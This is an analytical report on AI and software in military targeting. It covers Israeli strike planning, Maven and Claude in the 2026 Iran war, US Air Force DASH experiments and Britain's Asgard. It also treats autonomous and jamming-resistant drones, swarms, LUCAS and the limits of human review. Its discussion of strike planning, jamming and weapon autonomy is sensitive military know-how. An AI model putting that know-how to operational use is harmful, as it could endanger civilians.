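Planners first work out where the target is inside a building or tunnel and which weapon can reach it. For a target 50 metres under an apartment block, they choose the type of bomb, its impact angle and the gap before the next bomb, which may be half a second or 2.2 seconds. Col. S., the reserve officer in charge, said a tenth of a second can decide whether a strike succeeds.

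Some strikes fail because of simple mistakes. In September 2024 the Israeli air force attacked a low building where Ali Karki, a senior Hezbollah commander, was hiding, but it apparently used too small a munition. Shrapnel hit Karki in the leg, and he left hospital within days. He died soon afterwards in Nasrallah's bunker.

A larger bomb is more likely to kill the target but also endangers more people nearby, so planners prepare the collateral damage estimate at the same time. Military engineers tell them how likely the building is to collapse, and the planners adjust the weight of explosive. They also work out how many people would die if the intelligence were slightly wrong, such as if the target were in another room or on another floor. S. said they even count a Hamas member's wife sleeping beside him.

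The estimate then goes to whoever can approve the strike. Maj. R., a senior planner, adds his own opinion, such as a warning that a strike will probably kill more than ten civilians. Sensitive strikes need approval from the air force commander, the regional commander or the chief of staff. Legal advisers work in the centre permanently, so planners don't have to send a file elsewhere and wait for advice. The officers did not say how long the advisers have for each target or how often they object.

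The air force also sets thresholds for how much civilian harm it will accept. S. said it revised them more than 100 times during the war, or about once a week over two years. "The policy of July 2024 was not the policy of October 2023," he said. An officer could therefore approve a strike one month and have to refuse or refer an identical one the next. Planners can see at once whether a strike is within the thresholds, which saves time, but the thresholds do not replace the proportionality judgement.

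The four hours for Deif began when the centre received the mission on 13 July 2024 and ended when the bombs hit his compound in Khan Younis, so they exclude the decades-long search for him. In that time planners considered how the buildings might collapse, how many displaced people were sheltering there and which other senior Hamas members were present. Gaza's health ministry said the attack killed at least 90 people. Ynet describes the weapons as two small bombs, though reports at the time described several much heavier ones.

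In June 2025, during Israel's first war with Iran, planners saved time by redirecting aircraft that were already flying. Maj. R. changed some flights' missions three times. A jet might be on its way to attack missile launchers when intelligence located a senior officer of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. Planners could divert that jet or send another from Israel, which is about 1,600 kilometres from Tehran, nearly two hours at the speed of an airliner. Diverting a nearby jet could therefore save far more time than faster planning. But the launchers might then escape, and the jet would be carrying bombs chosen for a different target.

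Maj. R. did not explain what checks fit into five minutes. A strike on a launcher in an empty desert may need few checks, but a strike on an officer in an apartment block needs an estimate for the whole building. Five minutes seems very short for that unless planners have already studied the building.

After a strike, the centre investigates failures, which have included bombs that missed or did not explode and attacks that killed Israeli hostages. The chief of staff has ordered planners to keep a file of their calculations for every strike. The IDF could use these files to compare predicted deaths with actual ones, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

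S. cited the 2025 attack that killed Hamas commander Mohammed Sinwar beneath a Gaza hospital as proof of how precise the planning had become. He said it left the emergency room next door undamaged. Gaza's civil defence agency said the attack killed at least 28 people, and the hospital stopped operating. Both accounts could be true, because a strike can leave one room undamaged and still put a hospital out of use.

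### LOCHEM and Matzpen's other tools

Nahalat Binyamin plans individual strikes in detail, but in a large air campaign hundreds of strikes also have to be coordinated. Each aircraft needs fuel, the right bombs and a clear route, and must not attack a place that friendly troops have just entered. The air force manages this with LOCHEM (also spelled Loham), a program from Matzpen, the software unit in the IDF's AI division. LOCHEM links the target bank to the available aircraft, munitions, fuel and ground forces, Ynet reports. Planners use it to build waves of attacks, and it sends each mission to the pilot. The air force first used it in the June 2025 war, after years of development, and Matzpen had improved it by the 2026 war.

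Several other Matzpen programs work alongside it:

- Maestro shows the same picture of the fighting to the air force, intelligence, regional commands and General Staff, and now includes the strike plan.
- Gantt-IT keeps the timetable, so that two units do not attack the same objective at once. Staff used to arrange this by phone.
- Tashan records enemy launches and where they land.
- Pkuda helps staff draft orders and compares them with earlier ones.

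Matzpen's commander, Col. Rotem Beshi, told The Jerusalem Post that gathering some of the data for operational decisions used to take days and now takes hours, or sometimes minutes. The newspaper reports that LOCHEM handled all the planning for attacks on Iran. This probably means every plan went through the program, not that the program made every choice.

Beshi declined to say how the software had affected the ranking of Israel's targets. The ranking determines which targets planners work on first and how much time they have for the rest. IDF sources had told the newspaper that 2,600 of the targets were military-industrial and 2,200 were linked to the regime's hold on power. Beshi also would not say how Matzpen's work differed between missile sites and the forces Iran uses against protesters. He gave no figures for how long approval took or how often officers rejected what the software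 proposed. His account supports the claim that staff gathered data faster, but it does not show whether they chose targets better.

Tashan is the clearest example of a system that speeds up strikes. The air force uses it to locate launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after they fire, according to Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers and could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, said in ChinaTalk's *No save point* that the 2026 hunt for Iranian launchers was "much, much more successful". He credited better surveillance and precision weapons as well as faster response, so at most part of the improvement is due to Tashan.

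The IDF has also begun using AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. A senior officer told Ynet that some already work in classified systems. He did not name the systems, so it is unknown whether any of the agents help plan strikes. More is known about Genie, the IDF's internal chatbot. It answers questions about orders and missions and summarises classified documents, and Ynet reports that it also advises commanders on how to manage combat.

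Israel and the United States shared much of their data in the 2026 war. Matzpen wrote software that translates between the two militaries' systems. When an American drone identifies a group of fighters in Iran, the location can go straight to an Israeli drone operator or pilot. This removes a slow exchange between headquarters, but the Israeli crew may have to rely on another military's identification.

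The senior officer said the IDF could not have carried out strikes on this scale without automated tools that coordinate hundreds of actions at once. Ynet reports strikes on more than 15,000 targets in 15 days but does not make clear whose strikes it counted. The total may well include American attacks, because The Jerusalem Post later reported around 18,000 Israeli strikes on Iran for all of 2026.

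### Maven and the first day over Iran

The closest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir develops for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to have AI search drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, explains how the system works. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user selects the box and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm ranks the options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Maven also has text tools, which ran on Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war.

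That description comes partly from public demonstrations, which make the process look simpler than it is. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes more stages in American planning. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of striking them. Other staff turn the results into a war plan and then into orders for aircrews. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says AI tools can also help with collateral damage estimates and damage assessment, but that it is unclear how closely people oversaw these functions in Iran.

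Maven seems to save time in large part by reducing clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move targets by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, said analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Reducing this work need not reduce the time spent on judgement. An analyst who no longer has to copy coordinates between screens could use the time to check whether a building is still a barracks, unless commanders ask for more targets instead.

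Maven became best known for the first day of the 2026 war, 28 February, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report, linked that total to Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance at the time, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he named no systems. By September, Stanley was openly crediting Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

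A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long each strike took from detection, because planners can spend months preparing targets for the opening of a war and then attack them all together. One of the buildings American forces hit that day was a school in Minab that had once belonged to a military base.

Later figures suggest that preparation explains much of the first day's total. Stanley said in a sworn statement that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. If 1,000 of those were on the first day, the next three days averaged about 330 each. Al-Monitor cites an estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. In his *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services*,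 Cooper (2026) gave the official total of more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days, which is about 355 a day.

CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That would put the earlier limit at about 100, but on 21 March 2003 American-led forces fired about 500 cruise missiles at Iraq and flew hundreds of bombing missions. The comparison makes more sense if it refers to how many new targets staff can prepare in a day, but CSIS does not give the earlier figure or explain how it was measured.

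Even with faster planning, an air force still needs enough aircraft and bombs. Stanley asked in September whether American supply chains could sustain the pace of the Iran campaign for months or years. He said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not yet at connecting its logistics data.

Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Not all of these users select targets. Marines also use Maven to file routine situation reports, and the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

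### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Another widely repeated claim is that Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. The figures come from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a Georgetown University study, and describe an exercise. They predate the 2026 war with Iran, although Ynetnews, citing The Times of London, reported that identifying targets took a unit of 2,000 soldiers in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and "just 20" in the Iran war.

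Probasco studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. Probasco concluded that a targeting cell of about 20 people had performed as well as the 2003 cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff.

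The study does not define "performance" or give either cell's number of targets, speed or error rate. The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, against an enemy who moved and hid, while the newer cell's result comes from an exercise. The count of 20 covers only the targeting cell, but at least 21 companies helped build the software, and people elsewhere operate the satellites and maintain the databases. Maven probably lets a small cell handle much more work than before, but nobody appears to have shown that the hundredfold reduction in staff held in Iran.

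Probasco also reports that the army next wants firing units to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to reject targets. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. Probasco does not state how many people would share them, but the goal would require either many more decision-makers or very short reviews.

### What the DASH experiments measured

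The US Air Force has published more about its tests than about Maven in combat. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers watched military staff solve planning problems, built tools to help, and compared the results with and without the tools. The first experiment lasted two weeks in April, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The air force said the tools made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

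DASH 2 tested how well software could match weapons to targets. Six companies and one air force team had two weeks to build their tools. Staff without software produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was about 400 times faster per plan. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

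Accounts differ on how good the tools' plans were. The air force's own report, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, describes the tools as about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and Henley adds that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and described subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

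Checking for subtle errors uses up some of the time the software saves. Suppose three of the ten plans are unusable and an expert needs two minutes to check each plan. Checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three plans themselves. The expert could stop at the first good plan, but would then make little use of the other nine.

In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British staff took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and judges considered 48 per cent of their options usable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were usable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

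Those figures compare typical human performance with the best of several tools. The air force does not appear to have published the average for all the tools, which would be a fairer comparison. The test was also harder for the staff than their normal work. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told Breaking Defense that the test was designed to give them unfamiliar problems under time pressure. They had about 20 pages of new material to remember, and used unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The company behind the best tool had reorganised all the data in advance so its software could read them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that producing options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational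 use.

The simulation could not fully include weather either, so organisers told participants when a storm had closed an airfield or delayed a flight. DASH 3 shows that well-prepared software can quickly combine more information than tired people can remember, but not that it would produce 97 per cent usable plans in a war, where some of the information would be wrong.

### Britain's Asgard project

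The British Army is trying to speed up the whole sequence from detection to attack. Its Project Asgard connects sensors, attack drones and longer-range weapons through a digital network, and uses AI software to help soldiers find targets and decide how to strike them. In July 2024 General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said he wanted his forces to see twice as far, decide in half the time and strike at twice the distance with half as many munitions.

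The Ministry of Defence signed contracts for Asgard in January 2025, and troops tested a prototype in Estonia four months later, during Exercise Hedgehog, which is very quick for a British defence project. Asgard is an early part of a larger "digital targeting web", for which the government promised more than £1 billion and set a target date of 2027. The web would let a ship or satellite find a target for a jet, a drone or a gun crew to attack.

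Asgard's aim of halving decision time is modest compared with the 400-fold gain in DASH 2, but it covers far more of the work. The ministry does not appear to have published how long each step took in Estonia or how many targets the software identified correctly, so it is too early to tell whether Asgard has met that aim.

### Why approval becomes the slow step

When software speeds up some steps of an attack, the others take up a larger share of the time. If an attack takes two hours from first detection to strike, and software makes identification and planning ten times faster, the whole attack would speed up by less than that because the other steps would take as long as before. These numbers are invented, and in practice some steps would overlap.

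| Step | Before, minutes | After, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 5 |
| Identification | 30 | 3 |
| Planning | 60 | 6 |
| Approval | 15 | 15 |
| Flight | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 39 |
| Approval's share of the total | 12.5% | 38% |

The officer who approves the strike takes exactly as long as before, but the review now accounts for 38 per cent of the time instead of 12.5 per cent. If software makes identification and planning *k* times faster, the total in minutes is:

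30 + 90 ÷ *k*

The software does not change the 30 minutes spent on detection, approval and flight. Even if it made identification and planning instant, the attack would be only four times faster, and approval would take up half of the remaining time.

Further improvements to the software save less and less time. Another tenfold improvement would save about eight minutes. Cutting the officer's review in half would save seven and a half, and a commander could order that the same day without buying anything. Halving the review would now shorten the attack by 19 per cent, compared with only 6 per cent before the software was introduced.

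A queue of targets awaiting review adds to the pressure. One team used to spend 90 minutes identifying and planning each target, so a single officer could keep up. The team now finishes a target every nine minutes, but the officer still needs 15 minutes to review each one. In an eight-hour shift, the team prepares 53 targets and the officer reviews 32, leaving 21 waiting. A second officer would clear the queue without shortening any review, though each target would still take 39 minutes.

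Commanders can speed up strikes somewhat without giving officers less time to consider them. A lawyer who sits with the planners, as at Nahalat Binyamin, can raise objections while they work instead of waiting for a finished file. Keeping an aircraft overhead shortens the flight to the target. Commanders can also approve a type of target in advance, such as a kind of vehicle, though that approval doesn't verify any particular vehicle.

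In this example, a missile launcher that drives away after 35 minutes would escape the 39-minute attack. Cutting the review from 15 minutes to ten would let the strike arrive a minute before the launcher left. For a fixed building, the same cut would only let the officer approve more strikes in a day.

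## How weapons carry out an attack without an operator

Some weapons can finish an attack without an operator. A person makes the last decision, and software does the rest seconds or hours later. A longer gap allows more to change around the target. By contrast, when Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024 with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, people still steered every machine remotely, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

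| Weapon | What a person decides beforehand | What software decides later | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence in automatic mode | Which places to protect and which kinds of threat to engage | Which interceptor to fire at which missile | Minutes during an attack, or days if the system is left on standby |
| Loitering munition that homes on radar | Where to search and which types of radar to attack | Which radar to attack, and when | Up to several hours |
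| Drone with terminal guidance | The individual target | How to steer the last stretch | Seconds, or about a minute |
| Swarm | A list of targets or an area, and how many drones to send | Which drone attacks which target, and in what order | Minutes to hours |

### Choosing interceptors

Ofek 324, a technology unit of the Israeli Air Force, developed one program that tracks aircraft in and near Israeli airspace and another that tracks ballistic missiles, Ynetnews reports. The software also predicts where and when a missile will land, so that sirens sound only in the places at risk. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, uses the same kind of prediction to avoid firing at rockets heading for open ground.

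People cannot decide fast enough which launcher should fire at which missile in a large attack. If 40 missiles are approaching and eight launchers could each reach any of them, there are 320 possible pairings, and the best choice changes whenever an interceptor hits or misses. Officers can still supervise the defence as a whole, hold back some interceptors or switch off the automatic mode.

Decoys and debris often cause failures. A missile that breaks up on its way down can look like several missiles, and the software may fire at all of them. FlightGlobal puts the price of one PAC-3, an interceptor for the American Patriot system, at $4 million to $7 million, with only about 600 delivered a year. Firing 50 at debris would use up a month's production. A worse mistake is to classify a friendly aircraft as a missile, as Patriot batteries did in 2003.

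### Harpy and the search for a radar

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air defence radars. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect to find radars. The Harpy circles there, and when it detects a signal that matches a type of radar in its memory, it dives at the source. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon because nobody approves the attack on that particular radar. It was in service decades before the current wave of AI.

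An anti-radar missile fired from a jet also homes in on a signal, but it arrives within minutes and is usually aimed at a known radar. A Harpy can search for more than two hours. In that time the enemy could move a radar from a hilltop to a school playground, and the Harpy would still attack it because it can't detect the school. The crew's main precaution is to choose an area with few civilians, which depends on the information they have at launch.

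The enemy can also switch the radar off, which leaves the Harpy with no signal to follow, or set up a cheap transmitter as a decoy. But a signal from an air defence radar is unusually good evidence of a military target, because few civilian objects emit anything like it. By contrast, a truck or a man with a phone could be either military or civilian.

The company's later Harop added a camera and a radio link, so an operator can look at the target and call off the attack shortly before impact, but only while the link works.

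### Why jamming encourages autonomy

A jammer drowns out a radio signal by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. It can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, or block the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. CSIS reports that Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres in nine seconds, so a pilot can fly it for many kilometres and then lose the video feed seconds before impact.

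Drones can lose contact with their operators even without enemy jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. The Hornet, an attack drone with a Starlink terminal, can lose its satellite connection when it dives steeply, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (2026).

Some responses to jamming keep the pilot in control. Crews can change frequencies, though the enemy soon adapts. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device was obsolete within three months. Fibre-optic cable, which Russia's Rubicon also uses, works better. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses now have a cable, up from about a fifth. But a cable adds weight, limits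 range and can snag on trees.

Software that needs no link avoids both problems. The Estonian team moved on to a system that navigates by camera when jammers block every radio and satellite signal. As jamming improves, such software becomes more valuable, even to commanders who would rather keep a pilot in control. Ukraine's success with cable shows that armies can keep pilots in control over short distances despite jamming, but cable is no use for a drone that has to fly hundreds of kilometres.

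### Hit rates with terminal guidance

A drone with terminal guidance still needs a pilot to find the target. In the Ukrainian system VGI-9, the pilot flies the drone to the area, identifies the target on live video and locks on to it. The drone then steers itself, and the pilot can make small corrections if the link survives. According to CSIS, drones can typically recognise a target from about one kilometre away in combat and from up to two kilometres in good conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers one kilometre in 36 seconds.

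In those 36 seconds, the crew of a damaged vehicle could climb out with their hands up. If the link has failed, the pilot cannot see this or stop the drone. If smoke, fog or trees hide the target, the drone may miss or follow something else.

According to the best-known figures, from CSIS, about 10 to 20 per cent of ordinary drones hit their targets, compared with 70 to 80 per cent of those with software that steers them on the final approach. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but the midpoints of the two ranges differ by a factor of five. At those midpoints, a unit needs an average of nearly seven ordinary drones for each hit, or 1.3 guided ones. Guided drones would therefore be cheaper per hit if each cost less than five times as much as an ordinary drone.

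These estimates come from interviews, some with companies that sell the software. CSIS cites no trial in which the same pilots attacked the same kinds of target with and without the software. "Hit" is also used loosely, since operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" and not on a tank's weakest point.

The software's benefit depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled operators told CSIS that they hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without it, so their success rate might only double. The software probably helps beginners most, and they can learn to use it in a day or less. The 80 per cent figure also began as a forecast by a Ukrainian official, who told Reuters in July 2024 that AI could raise hit rates to about that level, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Terminal guidance very probably makes drones much more accurate under jamming, but the fivefold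 gain is a rough estimate.

A drone pilot with the call sign Mex described a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025). In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-equipped drones, about half a per cent of that year's total. Terminal guidance spread widely among small attack drones in 2025 and among longer-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art, a newsletter on military technology.

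Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says people still play a significant part in every system now deployed, above all in choosing the target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres alone, an error on the way could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

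### Drones over Kyiv that look for their own targets

Russia appears to have accepted that risk. On 2 December 2026 it attacked Kyiv with Shahed-type drones throughout the day, killing at least nine people and injuring 49 by that evening's count. Two networks of jammers cover the city, one blocking satellite navigation and the other radio control. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky on defence technology, said drones with autonomous guidance were therefore hitting the city practically "at random", according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

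When jamming stops these drones from finding their target, some keep looking for one as long as they have fuel, while others strike wherever they are, he said, according to Vlasti.net, a Ukrainian news site citing the Financial Times. A drone of the first type is an autonomous weapon if it picks a new target by itself. A drone that falls on whatever is below it has not selected a target, so it is closer to a badly aimed bomb.

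The time between launch and impact is also far longer than with a small attack drone. Russia launches the jet-powered Geran-5 from about 400 kilometres away, and it cruises at 450 to 600 kilometres an hour, according to Ukrainian figures in Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*. It would reach Kyiv 40 to 53 minutes after launch, with enough fuel for roughly another hour. If it carries software that searches for targets, it could spend that hour searching over the city, which has about three million people.

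Jamming may save the power station or factory that Russia aimed at, but it cannot shoot down or redirect the drone, as Beskrestnov noted in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026). The drone still comes down somewhere with its explosives, so Ukraine has to shoot it down, and most of the effective missiles for that are imported.

Beskrestnov works for a government at war, and outsiders cannot tell from the damage whether software chose the building. But other analysts agree with his main point. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, says that some Russian drones and cruise missiles can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), American military analyst Rob Lee says that Russia already uses AI-equipped drones against Kyiv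 and Zaporizhzhia, and that their target recognition makes many errors.

The technology has changed quickly, and the drones that analysts now describe over Kyiv do not fit either of two assessments from the first half of 2025. In March, CSIS wrote that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. In June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described most of the technology as machine learning for narrow tasks such as homing and image recognition.

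### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide the work among themselves. A swarm of six drones attacking six launchers can assign one drone to each. If each drone instead picked a launcher at random, some would pick the same one, and on average they would attack only about four of the six.

Drones that attack as a group need radio links to share information and avoid duplicating each other's work. If jamming cuts those links, the duplication may return. Sharing information can also spread mistakes, so if one drone mislabels a school bus as a launcher, several could attack it.

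Ukrainian units have used small swarms in combat since about 2024. An officer sets the target, and the drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. One unit had used swarms this way more than 100 times by the autumn of 2025. In March 2025, however, CSIS described swarming as limited to small experiments and said nobody had yet developed a full swarm whose members decide and adapt together.

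American companies have since reported several trials:

- In Oklahoma, software from the US company Shield AI reassigned targets between different types of drone in flight without human help, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site. A larger drone relayed messages to the attack drones when jamming blocked the signal from the ground.
- On 8 October 2026 Honeywell Aerospace used the same software, called Hivemind, in a demonstration with two aircraft. One found and tracked a target, and the other flew to it and delivered a payload, according to Terrill (2026), in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*.
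- Hivemind has also flown several of the US Air Force's experimental combat drones in formation while they practised air-combat tactics, Shield AI said in Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

The accounts all come from the companies, and none includes a hit rate or the number of wrong identifications. They show that drones can share tasks in a planned test, but not how well they would do so against an enemy who uses decoys and jams the links. The same is true of a Chinese state company's swarm of more than 200 drones, which Ynetnews reports can divide up missions and make up for lost drones.

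Swarms also make it harder to say which machine is the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the decision to attack lies in the software that assigns targets, not in the drone that flies to them. A drone in a swarm might look semi-autonomous because it attacks only the target it receives. But if software chose that target and no person approved it, the whole swarm is an autonomous weapon.

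### Is LUCAS "fully autonomous"?

The United States first used LUCAS drones in combat on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Ynetnews reported soon afterwards that the drones operate "fully autonomously", communicate with each other in the air, divide up targets and attack Iranian radars without guidance from the ground. Official statements do not support such a strong claim.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, says its drones "are designed to operate autonomously" in *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025), but it does not say who chooses the targets. KVIA, a Texas television station, explained that "autonomous" may mean only that the drone needs no operator after someone has selected a target. FlightGlobal uses "fully autonomous" to describe the drone's take-offs and landings.

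Lauren Kahn, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told The Washington Times in March that LUCAS "is not an autonomous weapon system," though she said some of its functions are autonomous. A US official quoted in Business Standard's *What is LUCAS?* (2026) said the drones can coordinate in swarms but that human operators remain in the decision loop. According to Zona Militar, an Argentine defence site, the drone has two versions. One attacks fixed targets, and the other has cameras and can attack moving targets under an operator's control.

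Another reason to doubt the claim that the drones divided up targets is that the Pentagon chose Shield AI to add swarm software to LUCAS only in May, more than two months after the first strikes, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026). Earlier versions may have had simpler ways to coordinate, but Ynetnews seems to have described a planned capability as one already in use.

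Public evidence doesn't fully show how the LUCAS drone uses AI. When senators asked Maj. Gen. Steve Marks, director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about this, he said he could answer only in a classified session. The Washington Times also reports that a jammed LUCAS can complete its route and could carry out a lethal strike without human oversight. A drone flying to coordinates that a person chose, as a cruise missile does, could do this too.

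Even then, hours can pass between the last check of a target and the strike. The manufacturer lists a cruising speed of about 100 kilometres an hour for the version it sells as a practice target. At that speed, a drone launched 400 kilometres from its target arrives four hours after someone last checked what was there. An empty building could fill with people in that time, and the drone will still hit it unless an operator has a working link and a view of the site.

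Little is known about how well LUCAS performed. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called it "indispensable", but his spokesman would not say how many drones the military had used, according to DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones ‘remain ready’*. The military had only dozens at first. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a hit rate. Iran says it shot down one LUCAS in July and another in October. The United States had not confirmed the second loss when *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone That Was Flying* (DeCamp, 2026) reported it.

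Shield AI says Hivemind will let the drones in the planned swarm "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", while Breaking Defense reports that one operator will control any decision to strike. Both could be true if the software decides how to fly and the operator decides whether to attack. But Shield AI also promises that the swarm will work where communications are poor. If jamming cuts off the operator, the drones must either give up the attack or rely on an approval the operator gave earlier, perhaps before they had found the target. Shield AI planned to demonstrate the system in the autumn, but as of 5 December there appears to be no public report of the result.

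### Why missiles are different from people

Kahn pointed out that Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air defence system have had autonomous modes for decades without attracting the same scrutiny as LUCAS. There are good reasons for the difference, but her comparison is fair for a drone that only keeps steering through jamming.

An incoming missile is easy to recognise because very few civilian objects fly towards a city at several times the speed of sound. A small error rate therefore produces few false alarms. The same error rate would produce many more wrong targets if the weapon were selecting people, as it does on a list of suspects.

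Mistakes also have different consequences in missile defence and in attacks on ground targets. An interceptor fired at debris wastes money and may leave the defence short of interceptors later, whereas a drone that mistakes a farmer for a soldier kills him. Delay is more dangerous in missile defence, because a missile that gets through may kill the people it was aimed at. When the target is a soldier or a parked truck, an attacker can often wait and look again.

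Attacking people raises legal questions that intercepting missiles does not. Software made by the Ukrainian company ZIR can recognise infantry, civilian cars and tanks, according to CSIS. But recognising a soldier doesn't establish that attacking him is lawful, since he may be wounded, ill, a medic or trying to surrender. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who said he had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. A drone choosing targets without an operator would have to recognise when a soldier like him was surrendering.

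Supporters of more autonomy can reply that parts of the front in Ukraine have almost no civilians left, which makes them more like the open sea, where automatic guns already protect ships. That weakens the argument from false positives, but surrendering and wounded soldiers would still be present. Many opponents also object on principle to letting a machine decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes.

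Weapons that target equipment can still kill people. Harpy attacks radars, but it may also kill the soldiers operating them, and a drone that attacks tanks may kill their crews. Missile defence becomes more dangerous when many airliners or friendly jets are in the area, so commanders restrict where and when it may fire automatically.

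## How well people check a machine's recommendation

Armed forces that use targeting software usually cite human review as the safeguard against its mistakes. The IDF, for instance, says that an analyst independently verifies every target. The number of mistakes a review catches depends on the reviewers' working conditions and on how readily people agree with a machine.

### What a reviewer needs

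The officer with ninety seconds to approve a strike on a supposed launcher needs enough time to check the software's label and an independent source to check it against. That source could be video from another drone or a report from someone on the ground, but a second screen fed by the same software would repeat its mistake. It also helps to know how the software usually fails, because an officer who knows that it often confuses timber lorries with launchers will look for logs.

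The officer must also be free to reject a recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a problem of organisation first and screen design second. Reviewers have to know that they may overrule the software, and doing so must not hurt their careers. Where superiors measure output, as they reportedly did at Israel's target centre, every refusal makes an analyst look less productive, even if there is no formal penalty.

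### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defence system could decide not to fire, but they lacked most of the other things they needed to check the system's recommendations. Their missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

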